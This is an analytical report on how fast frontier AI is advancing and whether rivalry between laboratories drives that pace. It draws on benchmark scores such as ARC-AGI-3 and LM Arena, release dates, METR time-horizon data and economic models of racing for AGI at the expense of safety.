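The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed ARC-AGI-3 so that players couldn't rely on games they remembered. It was released on 25 March 2026 with 135 new puzzle games, of which only 25 are public. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and gets no instructions, so it has to find out by experiment what its actions do and how to win.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains the scoring. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h* / *a*)² for that level, with only a little extra credit for beating the human. If the human needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25 percent and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched the human on the first of five levels in every game and failed the rest would get 6.7 percent overall.

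At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, so the models must have failed many of the easy first levels or used far too many actions on them. The foundation reported that humans score 100 percent, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

Six months later, the test was close to solved. The table leaves out the many smaller models.

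| Date | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Private | 0.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Official | Private | 0.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Private | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Official | Private | 62.7% |
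| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's settings | Private | 99.9% |

The harness again made a large difference. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, as it does in its own products, and the score nearly tripled while the model wrote a sixth as much text (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out each company's special settings to keep the comparison fair (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

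Both positions are reasonable. Customers care how well a model works with the settings it is sold with, but someone comparing two companies needs to rule out the harness as the cause of the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised the 99.9 percent beside 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had almost certainly played with the official harness. The fairer comparison is 62.7 percent with 30.2 percent, which is still a large lead. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now publishes scores from both harnesses and declined to describe the model as AGI (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

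It is unclear whether companies trained their models for this test. OpenAI wrote that its settings did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this refers to the harness, not the training. The jump from 7.8 to 62.7 percent with the official harness must have come mainly from the model. GPT-6 Astra also improved greatly at using computers and at other long tasks that require similar skills, so general progress could explain the jump without any special training.

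The evidence is better for the two earlier ARC tests, in which a model works out a rule from a few pairs of pictures, supplied as grids of numbers that each stand for a colour. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct colours in its reasoning without being told which number stood for which, so it had clearly met ARC puzzles in training. A developer can go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, checking its solutions automatically and training it on the successful ones, possibly millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally". The model's knowledge of the colours isn't enough to establish intent, because the puzzles are widely available online.

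If companies did train on invented puzzles, the contest changed what they worked on, but not necessarily in a useful direction. Practice on ARC puzzles might improve a model's reasoning in general or only its performance on ARC puzzles. The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones so that narrow practice would help less. Its own trials suggest this is wise, because a specially written harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another game.

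### League of Legends and SIMA

On 25 November 2025, Musk proposed that xAI's next model, Grok 5, should play the world's best human team at League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. Sheep Esports reported that the reigning champions, T1, accepted and that a co-founder of the game's developer offered to discuss the proposal. Grok would have to watch a monitor through a camera and could not react or click faster than a person. OpenAI Five had an easier task in 2019 because it received the state of the game as numbers.

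By April 2026 nobody had set a date for the match (IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*), and there appears to be no public report that it has taken place. Musk also invited people to join xAI to help build a system that could win. He had similarly advised OpenAI in 2016 to attract researchers with a significant result, but xAI advertised the match before it had such a result. The challenge may have led xAI to train for the game, but the only sign of this is rumours about strong anonymous accounts on the Korean server, which xAI has not confirmed.

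DeepMind's SIMA agents, by contrast, trained on games but did not compete in a contest. The first SIMA, announced in March 2024, learned from people playing nine commercial video games. It saw only the screen, followed written instructions such as "climb the ladder", and used a keyboard and mouse. An agent trained on all nine games did better than agents trained on just one. On average, an agent that had never seen a game played it nearly as well as one trained specifically on it. These results are evidence that skills carry over between games. Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five could have provided such evidence.

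SIMA 2 followed in November 2025 and uses Gemini to interpret instructions and plan. According to DeepMind, people completed 71 percent of complex tasks and the first SIMA completed 31 percent, a rate that SIMA 2 roughly doubled. SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human examples, by attempting tasks set by Gemini and learning from Gemini's scores. DeepMind presented the work as a step toward robots and general assistants. No other company had entered a comparable agent in the same games, and DeepMind had been training agents in virtual worlds since it released its mazes in 2016. SIMA therefore probably reflects the laboratory's long-standing interests more than competition with a rival.

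## What release dates and benchmark scores show, 2024 to 2026

Olympiads and Pokémon test only a few skills, so people who want to know how fast AI is improving usually look at how often companies release models and how quickly the best test scores rise. These measures bear on three separate claims, although in 2026 both seemed to confirm that a fierce race was speeding up the whole field. The claims are that companies release products more often, that followers are catching up with the leaders, and that the frontier is moving faster. Each can be true without the others. If the leading laboratory stopped work for a year, its followers would catch up and might release a product every week, even though the best available model had not improved.

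### How often companies release models

Sullivan (2026), writing in *Fast Company*, counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September. Anthropic went from releasing one every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days in the second, while OpenAI went from one every 46 days to one every 51. But many of these models were repackaged versions of an earlier flagship, often at a new price, and the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed at either company during the year.

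The averages are based on very few releases. One every 46 days is about four in half a year, so there have been about four from Anthropic and two from OpenAI since the end of June. Moving a single release by a few weeks would considerably change either company's second-half average, so these figures are weak evidence that OpenAI has slowed down.

新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) described a chart, widely shared that month, on which OpenAI and Anthropic together went from one major model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days in 2026. The article then added at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese companies, which brought the combined rate to about one every six days. Adding companies to the count shortens the combined interval even if none of them releases models faster. Forty-two flagships from twelve companies in 265 days is an average of one every 76 days per company. The fall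 from 73 days to 18 is better evidence of faster releases, because it covers the same two companies throughout.

More frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster research, since a company that has finished one large model can turn it into several cheaper or more specialised ones. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said matched its own Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks and cost about 40 percent less to run than Claude Opus 5. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, and halved its prices compared with GPT-5.6, according to Mint's *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution*. Customers benefited, but none of the three models was much more capable than the best existing ones. The price cuts look like competition in the market for current products, which Dasgupta and Stiglitz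 distinguished from competition in research.

Rivalry probably explains a good part of the release schedule. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that laboratories time releases to keep market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public within a year, and Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a financial data company, thought each had to convince investors that it could keep producing better models. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC attributed the pace of releases to pressure from open models and a better understanding of what customers want. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) also connected the release of GPT-5.5, six weeks after GPT-5.4, with competition for business customers. All of them are outsiders, but their accounts agree with one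 another and fit what OpenAI did during its code red.

*Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), an analysis from the little-known site SwiftAlerts, found in June that only two of five laboratories were releasing models faster. It tested a suggestion by the business professor Ethan Mollick that laboratories whose AI helps with their research should release more models, and that this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. All five face much the same competitors, so competition alone does not explain the difference.

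### Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and the first week of September

Companies sometimes release models within days of each other, which looks like direct reaction.

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 2 September | Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash |
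| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |

Taboga wrote that American companies responded to Kimi K3 with rapid product releases, and Claude Opus 5 came out eight days after Kimi K3. Nobody can train and test a model of that size in eight days, so Anthropic must have had Opus 5 nearly ready. The timing has encouraged the idea that laboratories hold back finished models until a rival model appears.

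The release dates give little support to the idea that Anthropic brought Opus 5 forward by several weeks to answer Moonshot's K3. Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5. If Anthropic had hurried Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5, the first interval should be clearly shorter than the second. Two intervals are limited evidence, but Opus 5 seems to have arrived roughly on schedule, and K3 probably moved its release by a few days at most.

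Laboratories do have unreleased models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found three models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. But a laboratory may hold back a model because it is still testing it, or because the model is too expensive to offer to millions of customers. Confirming the idea of a strategic reserve would require a document showing that managers delayed a finished model and then released it because of a competitor, and no such document is public.

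The releases of early September are harder to explain by separate schedules. If Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI each independently released a model about every 40 days, the chance that all four would do so in the same calendar week at least once between January and early September would be about 2 percent. The chance would be somewhat higher if they released models more often, or if the calculation also included other groups of four companies.

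Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing of the releases was no coincidence, according to the Chinese site IT之家. Noah Faro of the start-up Farsight said that companies rent computing power from the same few suppliers, so a shortage can reveal that a rival is preparing something, and that gossip spreads quickly in the industry. Sam Altman attributed the timing to everyone having come back from their summer holidays. Holidays can also bunch releases in China, where four companies released flagship models in the week before the Spring Festival.

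Either way, the companies were probably choosing when to release work they had mostly finished. Faro considered GPT-6 Astra a new model but described most of the other releases that week as updates to existing ones, and OpenAI said Astra had taken years of research. A company that watches its rivals closely can move a launch by days or weeks, which greatly affects news coverage but hardly changes how good models are a year later.

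### Ratings on LM Arena

The most detailed evidence on whether followers catch up comes from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026). It uses LM Arena data on 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. LM Arena turns users' votes between pairs of answers into an Elo rating for each model. The analysis uses eight categories for which ratings were available throughout, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and instruction following.

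The top of the ranking became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, over the twentieth by 61 percent, and over the fiftieth by 66 percent. The number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding was not just a result of leading companies listing more versions of their models. When two models are 100 points apart, the weaker one should still win about 36 percent of votes.

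Customers also spread their use more widely across developers. Raman and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. This number is high when many developers have similar shares of use and low when a few dominate. It grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

They then asked whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They looked at each occasion when a developer's top-rated model changed, and measured two things in every category: how far the old model had trailed the best rival, and how much better the new model was than the old one. Twelve developers had at least four usable changes of this kind. Together they had 106, which gave 848 observations across the eight categories. The regression was

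improvement = *η* + *γ* + *β* × gap + error.

Here *η* accounts for each developer's usual improvement in the category, and *γ* for how much developers in general improved in it during the quarter. The coefficient *β* measures what the gap adds to the prediction. If *β* were zero, knowing that a company was far behind in coding would not help predict how much its next model would improve at coding.

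Raman and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.48 (standard error 0.117, 95 percent confidence interval about 0.25 to 0.71), so a gap 10 points wider was followed by 4.8 points more improvement. The coefficient was positive for ten of the twelve developers. It stayed close to 0.5 when they measured the gap to the second-best rival or to the average of the top three. It remained positive when they controlled for the old model's overall strength, and weaker models caught up the most.

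### Regression to the mean

A result like this can arise by chance, because a model's rating is an estimate. Suppose unlucky votes left the old model's coding rating 10 points too low. The gap to the best rival then looks 10 points too wide, and when a new model arrives with an accurate rating, the improvement also looks 10 points too large. The data would seem to show the company catching up even if it had done nothing about coding.

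Raman and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they used the uncertainty LM Arena publishes for each rating to calculate how much the errors should add to the coefficient, and subtracted that amount. The estimate fell only from 0.487 to 0.480, because the gaps between companies were much larger than the errors.

They also measured the effect of error directly by randomly dividing 116,257 individual votes from April to July 2025 in half and rating the same models separately on each half. A model cannot improve between two random halves of the same votes, so any "catching up" from one half to the other must be due to error. The coefficient averaged 0.10 over twenty divisions. The votes covered only three of the eight categories, but the result suggests error could explain at most a fifth of the estimated effect.

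*β* may also be too large because of a bias that neither check addresses. The regression compares each result with the developer's own average in the category, and the average developer contributed only about nine releases. In such a short series, a developer that is below its own average tends to rise afterwards even if its progress is random. This bias may help to explain why *β* was 0.85 for 2026 alone, when there were only 41 changes, compared with 0.46 for 2025. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that catching up is accelerating.

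### Whether companies respond to their rivals

Even if companies do catch up where they are behind, they may not be reacting to rivals. A gap can be wide because the company's own model is weak or because a rival's is unusually strong. Raman and colleagues separated these two causes in a further regression. The rating of a company's new model depended on the rating of its old one, but a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. The coefficient on the rival's rating was −0.08 with a standard error of 0.12, so the true effect could easily be zero and is unlikely to be large and positive.

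A company that has neglected mathematics can probably improve at it easily, because it has not yet tried the obvious methods and can learn others from published papers. It would therefore improve most where it was weakest even if it ignored competitors' scores. If fear of rivals were the main cause of this pattern, a company would probably work harder on coding after a rival pulled far ahead in coding, but the data show no sign of this. The test is not decisive, because companies may respond to a rival across all categories at once, or take longer than one release to respond.

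Raman and colleagues do not claim that competition caused the catching up, because rivalry and model development change together and they had no event that altered one without the other, as the breakup of the Bell System did for telephones. They offer a mathematical model in which each developer divides its investment among several capabilities to win as many comparisons as it can. In this model, followers catch up if returns diminish, so that the next million dollars buys a follower more improvement than it buys the leader. Their products may still differ, because a developer that is naturally better at one capability may keep specialising in it.

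The ratings partly fit that picture. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. Relative to their overall strength, models from Google and Meta did better in creative writing and long conversations and worse in coding and mathematics, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better at following instructions. Users' votes therefore also showed Google's weakness in coding, which delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro.

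The top models' ratings on LM Arena have clearly moved closer together, but it is less certain that followers are closer in capability. Open models remain about four months behind, and the same lag means a wider gap in capability when the frontier moves faster. One possible explanation for the closer ratings is that many voters ask fairly easy questions, on which they can no longer tell a very good model from a slightly better one. Ratings would then converge even if the models differed as much as before on difficult work.

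### Five measures of the frontier

Five measures bear more directly on the pace of the frontier. Four of them indicate that it has increased.

| Measure | Models covered | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Public models from all developers | Almost twice as fast after April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Public models from all developers | Doubling time down from about 7 months to 3.6 |
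| METR's study of Anthropic | Anthropic's public and internal models | About twice as fast since October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | OpenAI's base models | Falling about seven times faster since early 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | Google's models | No significant acceleration |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 37 tests into one score. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI noted that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and greater use of reinforcement learning.

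METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people on a large collection of tasks, then tested models on the same ones. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That rate is a tenfold increase each year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the earlier rate of doubling every seven months.

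METR also examined every model Anthropic had built, including unreleased ones. It estimated that Anthropic had improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. With public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

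METR's data also show no sign that pressure from rivals is making Anthropic release models it had held in reserve. If it were, Anthropic's public models would be catching up with its internal ones, and would appear to improve faster than the research behind them.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models, which measures how badly a model that has had only pretraining predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, whereas the usual relationship between compute and loss would suggest a slowdown. Unlike benchmark scores, this measure does not depend on anyone's choice of test questions, but it comes from one company and one kind of text. A loss that falls seven times faster also does not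 mean that the finished models become useful seven times faster.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

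Kavukcuoglu said in an interview the next month that AI was a major factor in the recent gains. Progress could still have continued at its old rate if other improvements were becoming harder to find. He may also have been describing work done after the October report, or promoting the company. The index is better evidence because Google calculated it from measurements, though outsiders cannot check it.

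### How far to trust the scores

The evidence that frontier progress has sped up is strongest in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked at four measures and found acceleration in three, all focused on these subjects. Computers can check whether a program runs or an answer is right, so developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning on a huge scale. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, tested models without outside tools and showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speedup.

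Time horizon estimates have become very uncertain for the best models because few existing tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that range spans more than a year of progress. A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than any single estimate, but evidence of a recent change in the trend depends heavily on the last few models, which have the widest margins of error.

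Better tests would help, but they are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including pay for the people who write the tasks.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them, which makes it hard to say how many times faster AI is improving. A rise from 60 to 70 percent may require much more progress than a rise from 50 to 60 percent, or much less. The time horizon curves sharply upward when plotted in hours but is nearly a straight line when plotted as the number of doublings. So if several indices bend upward together, the cause may be something they share, such as many coding tasks, rather than a general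 acceleration.

A small improvement in benchmark scores can make a large difference to programmers. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) considered GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025, incremental improvements over earlier models. Yet with them, coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work.

Rivalry can also distort the scores. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other on METR's time-horizon chart, which investors follow closely. A company that wants to lead has a reason to train its models for long programming tasks with clear answers. The models' time horizons would then grow faster than their usefulness for other work.

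Some internal company data suggests that this gap exists, whatever its cause. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Five months is a short period, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. Still, if reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration, progress should be slower on real tasks, which are often badly specified and have no automatic check.

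The frontier has therefore very likely been moving faster since 2024 in programming and mathematics. A similar speedup in other kinds of work is plausible but much less certain. There is good evidence at Anthropic and OpenAI of a second acceleration beginning in late 2025 or early 2026, but none in Google's index.

### Compute, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research

None of these measures separates the effects of competition from other causes of faster progress, some of which would produce the same curves in an industry with only one company.

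*METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the shorter doubling time mainly to rapid growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning. At first this was a small part of total training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of it, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute 40-fold a year for two years. By then it takes up all the training compute and can only grow as fast as the total. The post therefore forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 estimate shows no slowdown yet.

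AI-assisted research can also make scores rise faster, even if a laboratory faces no new rival and its compute grows at the same rate. Suppose its compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Its effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, which is about 3.6 doublings. If AI tools let its researchers make two years' worth of improvements to methods in one, methods contribute a factor of nine, and effective compute grows 36-fold, or about 5.2 doublings. If every doubling adds the same number of points to a score, the score rises 44 percent faster.

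Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI is taking on more of the work at both firms. According to 新智元, Anthropic reported that Claude could independently lead less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, 12 percent in May and 26 percent in August. Sullivan reported that OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its people until June, but that by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day.

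In its study of Anthropic, METR tried to separate the causes of the speed-up. According to Rodriguez, METR ruled out extra compute. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If that is right and the pace doubled, everything else, including any pressure from rivals, would have raised the pace by only about 20 percent.

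That estimate deserves caution, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Others had expected a much smaller effect. In the spring, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

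The dates also don't explain why progress accelerated. METR places the start of Anthropic's acceleration in October 2025, but four months later Claude could lead less than 1 percent of the company's research. AI that only assisted people may have had a large effect by then, since Willison says coding agents became reliable enough for daily work in November. But AI assistance can hardly explain the acceleration of April 2024, when chatbots could do little research. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning are more likely explanations.

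More compute may also have contributed, because the largest technology companies spent 55 percent more on equipment and buildings in 2024 than in 2023. Rivalry was an indirect cause, since fear of falling behind made executives less willing to wait. Rivalry may also have encouraged laboratories to hand research over to AI sooner. Even if a study credits the gains to chips or AI assistance, rivalry may still have contributed by affecting how much of either the companies used.

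OpenAI's pretraining is the best candidate for a more direct effect. METR dates the faster fall in OpenAI's loss to early 2026, a few months after Google credited part of Gemini 3's improvement to pretraining. This timing is consistent with OpenAI learning from Google that pretraining could still improve and moving people and chips to it. But the interval is so short that OpenAI must have begun some of the work before Gemini 3 appeared. OpenAI's coding agents also became much more useful during those months, which is another possible explanation. Records of when OpenAI reassigned researchers and compute would separate these explanations, but it has not published any.

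## Models and experiments on how much racing adds to speed

Release dates and test scores come from an industry full of rivals, but a researcher can remove the rivals in a mathematical model. Several such models now exist specifically for AI, and volunteers and language models have also played simplified AI races in experiments. Most of this work is about whether racing makes a disaster more likely, but it also bears on pace because the developers in these models take extra risks to finish sooner.

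### Cutting safety to finish first

One of the earliest models comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
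- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If *µ*, the importance of capability relative to cutting safety, is large, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

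In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the expected loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). More teams therefore mean less safety, because a team in a crowded race rarely wins and so is rarely harmed by its own carelessness, while the advantage it gets from being careless stays the same.

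The table gives the probability of disaster when *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because some teams learn from it that they need to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to cut safety whenever the second team is close behind. Teams that know nothing about capabilities prepare for an average rival and have no reason to go to extremes. AI companies are closest to the public case, in the last row of the table, because users rank their models publicly, although the companies hide their unreleased models.

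However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

The model doesn't measure time, but the winner's score is a rough indicator of speed. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to five raises the winner's average score from 0.33 to 1.27. About two thirds of that increase comes from cutting safety. The rest is because the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, which would be true even if the teams ignored one another. With more teams, the winner can therefore finish sooner without firms reacting much to their rivals.

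### How the number of firms matters

Later models differ on whether more competitors make each one more reckless. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. A single developer is the most careful, and two rivals are the least. Adding more rivals makes everyone more careful again if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

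The difference comes from how much a developer gains by being slightly stronger. In Polborn's contest this gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This value falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more developers. In the older model a small advantage is worth the same however many teams there are. There is no evidence from the AI industry about which assumption is closer to the truth.

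*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a different trade-off, in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Rivalry can therefore raise the pace without new money, a possibility that the simple patent-race example did not allow for.

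Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Suppose the first of two firms to build AGI earns 100 if all goes well, but there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each firm loses 300. The winner's expected payoff is then −20. A firm that drops out while its rival continues expects −90, and a firm that stays in with an even chance of winning expects −55. Both would be better off if neither raced, but each would do worse by dropping out alone.

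This happens only above a critical number of firms, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Below that number, AGI has a positive expected value for the firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may reduce the danger because firms can do more safety research. A limit on computing power would therefore slow the race however many firms there are, but with few firms it might also make the race less safe.

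### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) expresses the effect of racing in months. Its model covers a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

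Two forces make the laboratories go faster than they would if they decided together:

- **The contest for the prize.** A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to become the commercial leader. This rewards each laboratory for speed, but it does not reward the three as a group, since one of them will win the prize however fast they go.
- **The hazard externality.** A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all three, but each considers only its own loss. It therefore bears a third of the risk that its speed adds.

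The length of the takeoff period, *T*, depends on the research share *x*:

*e*^(*γT*) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^*ε* × (*e*^(*γT*₀) − 1)

In the starting case, laboratories spend *x*₀ = 50 percent of their compute on research and take *T*₀ = 18 months. The exponent *ε* is 0.5, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve. Its growth rate is *γ*, so *e*^(*γT*) equals 2^(*T*/12).

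Suppose a laboratory halves its research share to 25 percent. The last bracket is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83. Halving the share multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, which is 2 to the power 1.84, and 12 × 1.84 is 22.1 months. Halving the research effort therefore adds only about four months. Diminishing returns partly explain why the delay is so small, but if compute did not grow, the period would still be about 25.5 months. With compute growth, a slower laboratory makes up some of the difference because it reaches the later stages with more chips.

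The formula also suggests that a laboratory would gain little speed by taking compute from safety research. If it moved the entire 5 percent to capability research, it would finish in about 17.5 months instead of 18. Precautions that take time, such as months of testing before the next training run, might slow a laboratory much more, but the model does not include them.

The table shows the main results. The 37 months in the third row comes from putting Gan's research share into the formula.

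| Case | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
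| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Racing laboratories take 18 months, but would take 69 under the common rule that maximises their joint profit. The gap is so wide because a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 points of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under the common rule, only the 0.25 points for impatience remain.

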